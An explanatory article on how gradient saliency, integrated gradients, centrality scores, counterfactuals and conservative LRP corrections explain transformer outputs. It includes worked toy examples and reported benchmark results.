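# Saliency maps, centrality scores and counterfactual explanations for transformer models

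## What the three kinds of explanation ask of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often text, by repeatedly mixing information between the sequence's positions. Most current language models are transformers. They compute each output from a very large number of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a particular output directly from those parameters. Researchers have therefore built tools that give a short explanation of a single output. Gradient saliency scores each input word by how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word. Centrality scores treat the computation as a graph and rank its nodes by their place in it. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed input for which the model gives a different output.

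Gradient saliency comes from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel in a network that classifies photographs. They displayed the sizes of these derivatives as an image, called a saliency map. A large derivative meant that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

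Centrality comes from network analysis. The best-known example is PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A simple count of incoming links is a poor guide to a page's importance, so PageRank also takes into account where those links come from.

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning through a legal debate over whether European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that the law contains no such binding right, and that an explanation can be useful without exposing the algorithm. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can understand this explanation, contest it or act on it.

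### From a sentence to an output

A sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, might receive the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb".

The model works on tokens, which can be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, smaller pieces of words. Assume here that each of the nine words is one token. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a learned table. Embeddings had 512 dimensions in the original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The two occurrences of "is" have the same table entry, so the model also needs information about position. The original transformer supplied this by adding a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding.

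From here on, each position has a running vector. Each layer reads these vectors and adds two updates to them, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies each running vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between position i and position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length d. A softmax then turns the matches into attention weights:

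a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The weights for each position i are positive and add up to one. For example, matches of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream at position i. Several heads do this in parallel, eight in the original model. An attention weight gives the share of j's value vector in the average but does not show the vector's content or length, which is one reason researchers distrust raw attention weights as explanations.

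The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately, so "superb" can affect the vector at another position only through attention. The MLP expands the vector (from 512 to 2,048 dimensions in the original transformer), applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and shrinks the vector back.

Modern transformers also normalise the vectors before each of these two blocks. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Models such as Llama 2 use a variant, RMSNorm, that leaves out the subtraction. Both divide by a number that depends on the whole vector, so changing one entry rescales all the others.

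The model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix to get logits, which are unnormalised scores, one for each possible output. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because every block adds its output to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can split a logit into a sum of contributions from the heads, the MLPs and the original embedding.

### Encoders, decoders and the causal mask

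In an encoder such as BERT, every position can attend to every other, so the vector at "thin" can include information from "superb", five words later in another clause. A common way to build a classifier is to add a small output layer to an encoder. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, for example, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) added a special classification token to each sentence and computed the label from that token's final vector. A sentiment classifier of this type has two logits, and the difference between them is a natural quantity to explain.

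A decoder such as GPT-4 predicts the next token from the tokens so far. A causal mask blocks information from later tokens by setting every match with a later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weight zero. In a decoder, the vector at "thin" therefore contains no information about "superb", and only the positions from "superb" onward can combine the two judgements. The mask also favours early tokens in any tally of attention, because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warn that their scores would inherit this bias on a decoder without a correction. Some models have both an encoder and a decoder. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how T5's encoder processes the input and its decoder draws on the result through a further set of attention weights.

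Explaining a decoder also requires choosing which score to explain, because a decoder has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Many of those tokens are candidates for the same position because of grammar as well as meaning. Ferrando and colleagues describe a contrastive solution, which is to explain the difference between the logit of the predicted token and that of a chosen alternative. If a user asks a decoder for the sentiment of the review, the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" can be used in place of the classifier's score.

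### Three questions with three answers

Suppose the classifier judges the example positive. Someone who wants to know why could mean at least three things:

- Which word moves the score most if its embedding shifts slightly?
- Which word holds the most central place in the flow of information from the input to the output?
- Which smallest edit would turn the verdict negative?

A toy model shows how the answers come apart. Let s be the strength of praise in the word about the acting and p the same for the word about the plot, and let

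score = 2 · tanh(s) + p

with a positive verdict whenever the score is above zero. The function tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at 1. Give "superb" the value s = 3 and "thin" the value p = −1, and suppose that no word about the plot goes below −1.5. The score is then 1.99 − 1 = 0.99, so the verdict is positive.

A small step in p moves the score by the full size of the step. The same step in s moves it by only about 2% as much, because the curve is nearly flat at s = 3. The score is therefore about fifty times as sensitive to "thin" as to "superb". Yet no replacement for "thin" can change the verdict, since even at p = −1.5 the score stays at 0.49. Replacing "superb" with a neutral word (s = 0) does flip the verdict, dropping the score to −1, even though the gradient for "superb" is tiny. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the slope at the present input,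 while the replacement tests an input some distance away.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) turns the second sort of result into two measures, necessity and sufficiency. A part of the input is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the model's output. It is sufficient if changing the rest of the input never changes the output. In the toy model, "thin" has zero necessity despite its steep slope, while "superb" is sufficient for the positive prediction.

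Computing centrality requires an attention pattern for the toy model. Suppose the position of "but" collects information from "thin" and "superb" in the first layer, and the classification token takes most of its information from that position in the second. The word "but" is then the most central in the graph, even though it does not appear in the formula and changing it to "and" leaves the score at 0.99. Its position relays what the other two words contribute. Similarly, the vectors in higher layers of real models mix information from many tokens.

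Abnar and Zuidema compared input gradients with attention flow, their estimate of how much information could pass from each token to the output along the edges of the attention graph. They used rank correlation, where 1 means that both methods rank the words in the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.61 at the top layer of a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was only 0.14 for a sentiment classifier, a small BERT variant trained on film reviews, though that figure is based on 100 sentences and varied widely between them. A low correlation could also mean that one of the two methods is bad, so the toy model is the better argument that correct answers can differ.

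Methods within a family also disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5. They trace such conflicts to each method's assumptions, such as what the absence of a word means, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

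### Two meanings of "feature centrality"

"Feature centrality" is not the standard name of any one method, because "feature" has more than one meaning. In much of the literature on explanation, a feature is a piece of the input, here a token. Centrality then ranks tokens in the attention graph, whose nodes are the tokens at each layer and whose edge weights are attention weights. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) computes a PageRank-style score, TokenRank, from a single attention matrix. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses PageRank on attention to estimate which tokens matter most, so that a model can drop the others from its memory.

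An internal feature is a direction or unit within the network that researchers treat as a meaningful variable, such as one that becomes active on words of praise. Researchers often find these features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to re-express the model's activity as a small number of active units. An attribution graph links the tokens of one prompt to the active internal features and the output logits, with edges that estimate direct effects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds such graphs by replacing the MLPs with transcoders and holding the attention weights fixed. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) finds hubs in attribution graphs by computing centrality from the number of connections a node has and how often it lies on paths between other nodes. A token such as "but" and an internal feature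 for praise can both be central, but in different graphs and for different reasons.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and interventions

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heatmap that highlights "superb" is plausible because most readers would accept it. It could still be unfaithful if, for example, the classifier had only learned that reviewers who write "but" tend to end on praise.

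Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how it works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness to people, or utility, as a third property alongside the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness judged by degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some input, and it is more informative to ask how faithful a method is on a given task or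 kind of input.

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a token or an internal feature, running the model again and measuring the difference. They have no record of the model's reasons to compare the explanation with, but anyone with access to the model can replace "superb" with "dull" and observe what it does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines attribution scores as faithful if they predict the observed effects of a set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, provided the interventions are of a kind that the model's training covered.

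Deleting "superb" leaves "the acting is", a fragment unlike ordinary reviews, so the model's response may change as much because the input is odd as because the praise is missing. Sun adds that an intervention may remove useful context, or test only one kind of dependence. Interventions on internal features need an extra control. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) sets an internal feature to zero inside a sparse autoencoder and compares the result with an unedited run through the same autoencoder. Otherwise the autoencoder's reconstruction error would count as an effect of the feature.

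Some methods construct the explanation itself out of interventions on the input, and they serve as common points of comparison for the three families:

- Occlusion covers or removes one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did with patches of photographs.
- LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to its outputs in that neighbourhood.
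- SHAP scores a token by its average effect on the output when it joins different subsets of the other tokens, a rule that comes from game theory.

These methods need many runs of the model, while a plain gradient needs only one backward pass. The nine tokens in the example form 512 subsets, and each additional token doubles that number, so SHAP has to rely on sampling or other approximations for longer texts.

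## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients, step by step

A gradient saliency map needs only one backward pass because it reuses the procedure that trains the network. Training computes how the model's error changes with each parameter. A saliency method leaves the parameters alone and computes how an output changes with each entry of the input. On a transformer this takes three steps:

1. Choose one number to explain, F. For the film review, F could be the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative".
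2. Run the model on the sentence, then apply the chain rule backward through every layer to the token embeddings. Each token i gets a vector of derivatives, g_i = ∂F/∂x_i, with one entry for each dimension of its embedding x_i.
3. Reduce each g_i to a single number.

Tokens are discrete, so the backward pass ends at their embeddings, whose numbers can change slightly. The backward pass adds little time. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example on a Llama 3.2 model at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass.

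### Reducing a gradient to one score

Simonyan and colleagues justified the raw gradient with a linear approximation. Near the given input, F behaves like a weighted sum of the input's entries, with the gradient as the weights. For colour photographs, they scored each pixel by the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels. An embedding has hundreds of entries, and researchers usually combine them in one of two ways.

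The L2 norm, ‖g_i‖ = √(Σ_k g_ik²), measures the length of the gradient vector; the L1 norm adds up absolute values instead. Liu and colleagues prove that the L2 norm equals the largest change in F per unit of distance that any tiny shift of the embedding could cause. A norm is never negative, so it cannot show that "superb" pushes the verdict up while "thin" pushes it down.

Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, g_i · x_i, which can be positive or negative. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if the input were replaced with zeros.

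Suppose the gradient at some token is (3, −4), which has an L2 norm of 5. Its dot product with the token's embedding is 2 if the embedding is (2, 1), −7 if it is (−1, 1), and 0 if it is (4, 3). In the last case, F is as sensitive to the embedding as in the other two, but shrinking the embedding towards zero moves it at right angles to the gradient.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested which reduction finds the tokens a model uses in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted artificial tokens into some of the training texts and let those tokens alone determine the label. The trained models classified new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while models without this training did no better than chance. A faithful method should therefore rank the inserted tokens first. Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of shortcut on three datasets and measured precision, the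 share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut.

For BERT, the L2 norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations and 0.87 in the worst. Gradient × input scored between 0.29 and 0.59. On an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, gradient × input often did better. It found every single-token shortcut, while the norm scored about 0.5 on most tests. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Their test favours the norm in one respect, because it measures only whether a method locates the important tokens, not whether it gets the direction of their effect right.

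### Noise and saturation

A gradient describes a single point, and nearby points can have quite different gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise ε to the input n times and average the gradients:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) Σ_k g_i(x + ε_k)

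"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. It recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the input's range and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. It judges the maps by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with. The same formula works on token embeddings and requires one backward pass per sample.

Averaging over a small neighbourhood does not help when the whole neighbourhood is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this problem, called saturation, with a function of one variable:

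f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, and only x can have caused the change. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the raw gradient and gradient × input both give x a score of 0. SmoothGrad does hardly better, because if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 (10% of the range from 0 to 2), a sample would have to land five standard deviations below the input to reach the sloping part.

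Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

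The toy sentiment model of the previous section has the same problem. Its score was 2 · tanh(s) + p, with s = 3 for "superb" and p = −1 for "thin", which came to 0.99. Gradient × input gives "superb" 0.06 and "thin" −1, which add up to −0.94 although the score is positive. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the two words 1.99 and −1, which add up to 0.99.

Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points, so the method needs m backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, and using more points if they do not.

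### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted tests that delete parts of the input, since the model may simply be reacting to a damaged input. They therefore listed properties that a good method should have and looked for methods that have them:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one variable and produce different outputs, that variable gets a non-zero attribution. Raw gradients fail this in the saturation example.
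- **Dummy.** A variable that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they compute it internally.
- **Completeness**, or conservation. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- **Symmetry.** Two variables that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

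Completeness implies sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one variable, that variable must account for the whole difference in output. Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because they depend only on the function the model computes. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP also satisfy it, but layer-wise relevance propagation and the related method DeepLIFT do not.

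An earlier theorem from economics, about dividing the cost of a joint project, shows that only methods that integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, completeness and linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry.

Integrated gradients is no longer the only method that satisfies the axioms if a method may average over several paths. SHAP's game-theoretic rule, which averages over every order of changing the variables one at a time, also satisfies them all and can give different answers. For example, if F is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change in F to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path. The game-theoretic rule attributes half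 to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective". The axioms also don't specify the baseline, and that choice has large effects when the input is text.

### Paths and baselines for text

Interpolating between two embeddings produces vectors that correspond to no word and did not appear in training, whereas interpolating between two photographs produces faded photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. With this baseline, they found that a question classifier used the name "charles" as evidence of a yes-or-no question, which is plausibly a spurious association learned in training.

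In large language models, gradients along the path can outweigh the gradient at the actual input. Liu and colleagues used both methods to explain why Llama 3.2 predicted the word "liberal" in a sentence about a person. The gradient at the actual input highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave most of the weight to the first few tokens. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the earliest positions because such models direct surplus attention there. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

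They then compared methods on six models by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On Llama 3.2 3B, predicting the last words of stories, their measure of the fall was 1.12 for gradient × input and 0.69 for integrated gradients, which used 20 points and so needed about 20 times as much computation. The two methods scored the same on Qwen 2.5. On Gemma 3 4B, integrated gradients scored higher on the translation test, 1.34 to 1.17. But zeros are as unnatural in this test as they are in a baseline. With padding tokens instead of zeros, the difference on Gemma disappeared, while the one on Llama remained.

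*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose where to steer a model's output, found integrated gradients more reliable than raw gradients or SmoothGrad. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of these methods, so users have to test them on the model they want to explain.

Other baselines include the padding token, which fills unused positions in a batch of texts, and BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word during pre-training. Sarpong and Commey list further options, such as the average input, samples of training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. The experiment with planted shortcuts shows how much depends on this choice. For BERT and single-token shortcuts, with the logit as the target, the precision of integrated gradients was as follows:

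| Baseline | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

In tests by Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored identically to gradient × input, so following the path gained nothing. Using 1,000 points along the path instead of 100 rarely helped. The mask token was the best baseline overall, but it still scored well below the simple gradient norm on most tests.

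A mask can be a more principled baseline if the model has learned to treat it as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this case for a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several steps. The model learns during training to do this at any position. A standard decoder has no token with that role, so zeros and padding are both unfamiliar inputs. Even in a diffusion model, the vectors partway between the mask and a word don't correspond to any token.

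### Choosing the output to explain

A classifier's logit, probability and log-probability measure the same preference on different scales, but they can produce different maps. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This factor shrinks every token's score by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. But p varies along the path of integrated gradients, so the factor gives some points far more weight than others. This is consistent with Bastings and colleagues' finding that switching from logits to probabilities made little difference to plain gradients but cut the precision of integrated gradients with a mask baseline from 0.71 to 0.48 on the short film reviews.

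A decoder has tens of thousands of logits, and the differences between targets matter more. Write z_t for the logit of the predicted token t. The gradient of its log-probability is

∂ log p_t = ∂z_t − Σ_j p_j ∂z_j

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A word in the prompt that raises all logits equally has a large effect on z_t and none on the log-probability. The log-probability in effect compares t with a weighted average of all tokens, including t itself.

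Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, apply both reductions to the contrastive target described earlier, z_t − z_f, where f is the chosen alternative, or foil. With the dot product this gives

contrastive gradient × input = ∂(z_t − z_f)/∂x_i · x_i

In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input tends to highlight the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't favor "barking" over other such verbs. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out, and with "walking", "stop" does, because it suggests an activity someone would want to end.

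Yin and Neubig checked the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, where they could identify the word that determines the correct form. Contrastive maps ranked that word higher overall, while ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. This test assumes that GPT-2 relies on the word a grammarian would choose, so it is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Explanations raised the students' accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% with none to 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version.

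A foil is hard to choose when many continuations would be acceptable, as in translation. For such cases, Liu and colleagues propose targets that don't specify a token. One, Fisher Scope, finds the direction in which shifting the model's final vector would most change the whole next-token distribution, then scores each input token by its influence along that direction. Another scores input tokens by their influence on the model's confidence. The better of these two significantly outperformed integrated gradients and gradient × input in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations, even though the test measured the probability of a single token.

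### Gradients at a hidden layer

The backward pass can also end at a higher layer. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, argue that the early layers mostly handle word order and syntax, and that gradients taken after them reflect the task more clearly. They score each position by multiplying the gradient at layer l by the running vector there, just as gradient × input does with the embeddings. But by then, the vector at "but" may mostly carry information about "superb".

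To get back to words, Hou and Castanon use the language-model head, the part of a pre-trained model that turns a final vector into probabilities over the vocabulary. If the head reads the vector at "but" as 20% "superb", then "superb" receives 20% of that position's score. In full, with h_j for the vector at position j:

score(w) = max(0, Σ_j P(w | h_j) · (∂F/∂h_j · h_j))

On RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, removing the tokens that this method ranked highest hurt sentiment and news classification more than removing those that competing methods ranked highest. The method's weakest step is the translation back into words, because pre-training fits the head only to the last layer, and using it on earlier layers relies on a conjecture that all layers share one space. The formula also gives both occurrences of "is" in the example the same score, because it assigns credit to vocabulary entries rather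 than positions.

### Explaining long answers

Current models often write pages of reasoning before they answer, so a map for one next token covers very little of what they do. The usual extension keeps the generated response y fixed and explains its total log-probability:

F = Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Since F is one number, a plain gradient still needs only one backward pass. More elaborate methods can lose this advantage. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds information about curvature, and the compute it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, needs one backward pass per target token.

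Holding the response fixed causes a problem when only the final answer is the target. A number in the prompt may determine a line of reasoning, which then determines the answer. If the text of that line is held constant, the attribution misses this indirect influence. FlashTrace, a 2026 method described in *Tracing the Evidence*, addresses this by working backward in several hops. It finds the reasoning tokens that mattered for the answer, makes them the weighted targets of the next round, and continues back to the prompt.

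*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the reasoning and the answer together. The method scores the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the words under study. The backward pass then replaces each local slope with a secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the saturation example, the secant slope is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, the same result as integrated gradients but without integrating along a path.

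When two changing quantities are multiplied, such as attention weights and value vectors, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. The signed scores add up to the difference between the two runs, so users can sum them over sentences or passages. However, the scores depend on how the network's computation is divided into operations, so DeltaTrace does not satisfy implementation invariance.

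Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B by deleting prompt tokens in order of their scores and tracking the probability of the response. DeltaTrace scored best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks by one of two deletion measures. On mathematical problems it scored 0.23, where lower is better, against 0.35 for FlashTrace and 0.37 for AttnLRP. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that ask the model to look up several keys at once, scoring 0.35 against DeltaTrace's 0.43 on the largest of them.

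Thousands of token scores are hard to read, so some methods score larger units. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the prompt into sentences or lines, and splits the reasoning at blank lines, where models tend to separate their steps. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups integrated gradients by reasoning segment, with a padding token as the baseline. It records the strength of a segment's attributions separately from the consistency of their signs. It treats negative scores with caution because they may mark a mistaken step that the model needed to take before it found the solution.

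Diffusion language models need a different target, because they revise many positions at once. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients at every denoising step, with the model's current draft of the whole answer as the target and a masked prompt as the baseline. This gives one map per step, so a user can see when each word of the prompt affects the answer.

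## How attention and normalisation layers distort gradients, and the corrections

In the shortcut test, gradient × input often did worse on BERT than on an LSTM. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show that the transformer's layer normalisation and attention heads distort the method's scores.

To locate the problem, they apply gradient × input inside the network as well as at the embeddings. They call the score of an entry x_i in any intermediate vector its relevance:

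R(x_i) = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

A component conserves relevance if its input scores have the same total as its output scores. If every component did this, the token scores would add up to F.

The total relevance of a component's inputs is the sum of x_i · ∂F/∂x_i. If we multiply all the inputs by a number t, this sum is the rate at which F changes with t at t = 1, so it measures how F changes when all the inputs grow slightly in proportion. A linear layer without a bias conserves relevance because its outputs grow in the same proportion as its inputs.

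### Why layer normalisation cancels relevance

Leaving aside the learned scale and shift, layer normalisation computes

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(ε + Var[x])

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying x by t multiplies the mean by t and the variance by t²:

y_i(t) = t · (x_i − mean) / √(ε + t² · Var[x])

The derivative at t = 1 is y_i · (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])), which simplifies to y_i · ε / (ε + Var[x]). Multiplying by ∂F/∂y_i and summing over i gives the result that Ali and colleagues prove:

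Σ R(x_i) = ε / (ε + Var[x]) · Σ R(y_i)

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, only about a millionth of the relevance is left. This is because normalisation is almost scale-invariant. It removes the overall size of a vector, so making the vector slightly longer has almost no effect on the output.

For example, let x = (1, 3), ε = 0 and F = y₂ − y₁. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so y = (−1, 1) and F = 2. Any other pair with x₁ < x₂ also normalises to (−1, 1), so small changes to x₁ or x₂ leave F at 2. Both gradients are therefore zero, and gradient × input gives both numbers a score of zero.

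In a vector with hundreds of entries, most individual gradients are not zero, but the positive and negative products of gradient and input cancel when summed. Layer normalisation acts on each token's vector separately, so this cancellation happens in the same sum that produces the token's score. In models that normalise before each block, the residual connection carries some relevance around the layer, but these models also normalise the final vector before computing the logits. BERT normalises after every addition to the running vector, so every path from the output to the embeddings is affected.

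Integrated gradients conserves relevance in theory, but normalisation makes the integral hard to compute from a zero baseline. Suppose a normalisation layer comes directly after the embeddings, again with ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1. Its output reaches 99% of its final size within the first 0.7% of the path. A sum over 50 equally spaced points starts at 2% of the path, so it captures only about 0.3% of the change. Checking that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, would expose the error. The rapid change near zero may also be one source of the very large gradients that Liu and colleagues observed near the zero baseline.

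### Why attention heads break conservation

A token's vector supplies content for an attention head to average, but it also helps to determine the attention weights. If we treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer, the output at one position is

y = Σ_i a_i x_i

where the weights a_i are the softmax of the matches q_i. A match is the product of a query and a key, so multiplying all the vectors by t multiplies the matches by t². The softmax then concentrates more attention on the tokens that already had the best matches. The resulting rate of change is

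dy/dt = y + 2 · Cov(q, x)

The covariance is computed with the attention weights as probabilities. It is zero only if the matches are uncorrelated with the tokens' content, which is unlikely because the model computes the matches from that content. When it is not zero, gradient × input gives some heads too much relevance and others too little.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose contents are the numbers 3 and 1, with matches of 1.5 and 0.5. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 2.46. Gradient × input assigns 2.78 to the first token, 0.07 to the second and 0.39 to the token that supplies the query. These scores total 3.25 before rounding, which exceeds the output by 0.79, or twice the covariance.

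### Treating the weights and the normaliser as constants

Ali and colleagues correct both faults with a small change to the computation:

1. Run the model on the input as usual.
2. Treat every attention weight as a constant, so that each head becomes a linear layer that averages fixed shares of its inputs.
3. Treat the factor √(ε + Var[x]) in every normalisation layer as a constant, which makes these layers linear too.
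4. Run gradient × input on the modified network.

In the normalisation example, the standard deviation is now fixed at 1, so F = x₂ − x₁. The gradients are −1 and 1, and the scores are −1 and 3, which add up to the output of 2. In the attention example, the two tokens get scores of 2.19 and 0.27, which add up to 2.46. The token that supplies the query gets a score of 0.

In PyTorch, the correction takes one detach() call wherever a quantity should stay constant, and it doesn't change the model's output. Explaining a short film review from SST-2 took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient × input, because there are fewer derivatives to compute.

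The corrected method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In a linear layer, LRP shares out the relevance of each output j among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) · R_j

LRP was originally a method for image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to rank attention heads, so it stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest instead of continuing to the words. Later papers call the version by Ali and colleagues CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

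Ali and colleagues tested it in two ways. The activation test starts with a sentence of "unknown word" tokens and restores the real tokens, highest-scoring first. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. The pruning test removes the lowest-scoring tokens first and measures how far the logits move, where a smaller change is better.

| Method | Activation, SST-2 | Activation, IMDB | Pruning error, SST-2 |
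|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 |
| Normaliser constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 |

The normalisation rule produced most of the improvement. The attention rule alone slightly lowered the activation score on IMDB, but combining the two rules clearly improved pruning. These results date from 2022 and come from small models, including text classifiers with 81% accuracy on SST-2 and 88% on IMDB.

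Ali and colleagues also checked conservation directly. On SST-2, the corrected scores added up to nearly the model's output, with small differences that they attribute to biases in the linear layers. On a transformer that recognises handwritten digits, the totals from ordinary gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers also ignore the positional encoding, and so lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position.

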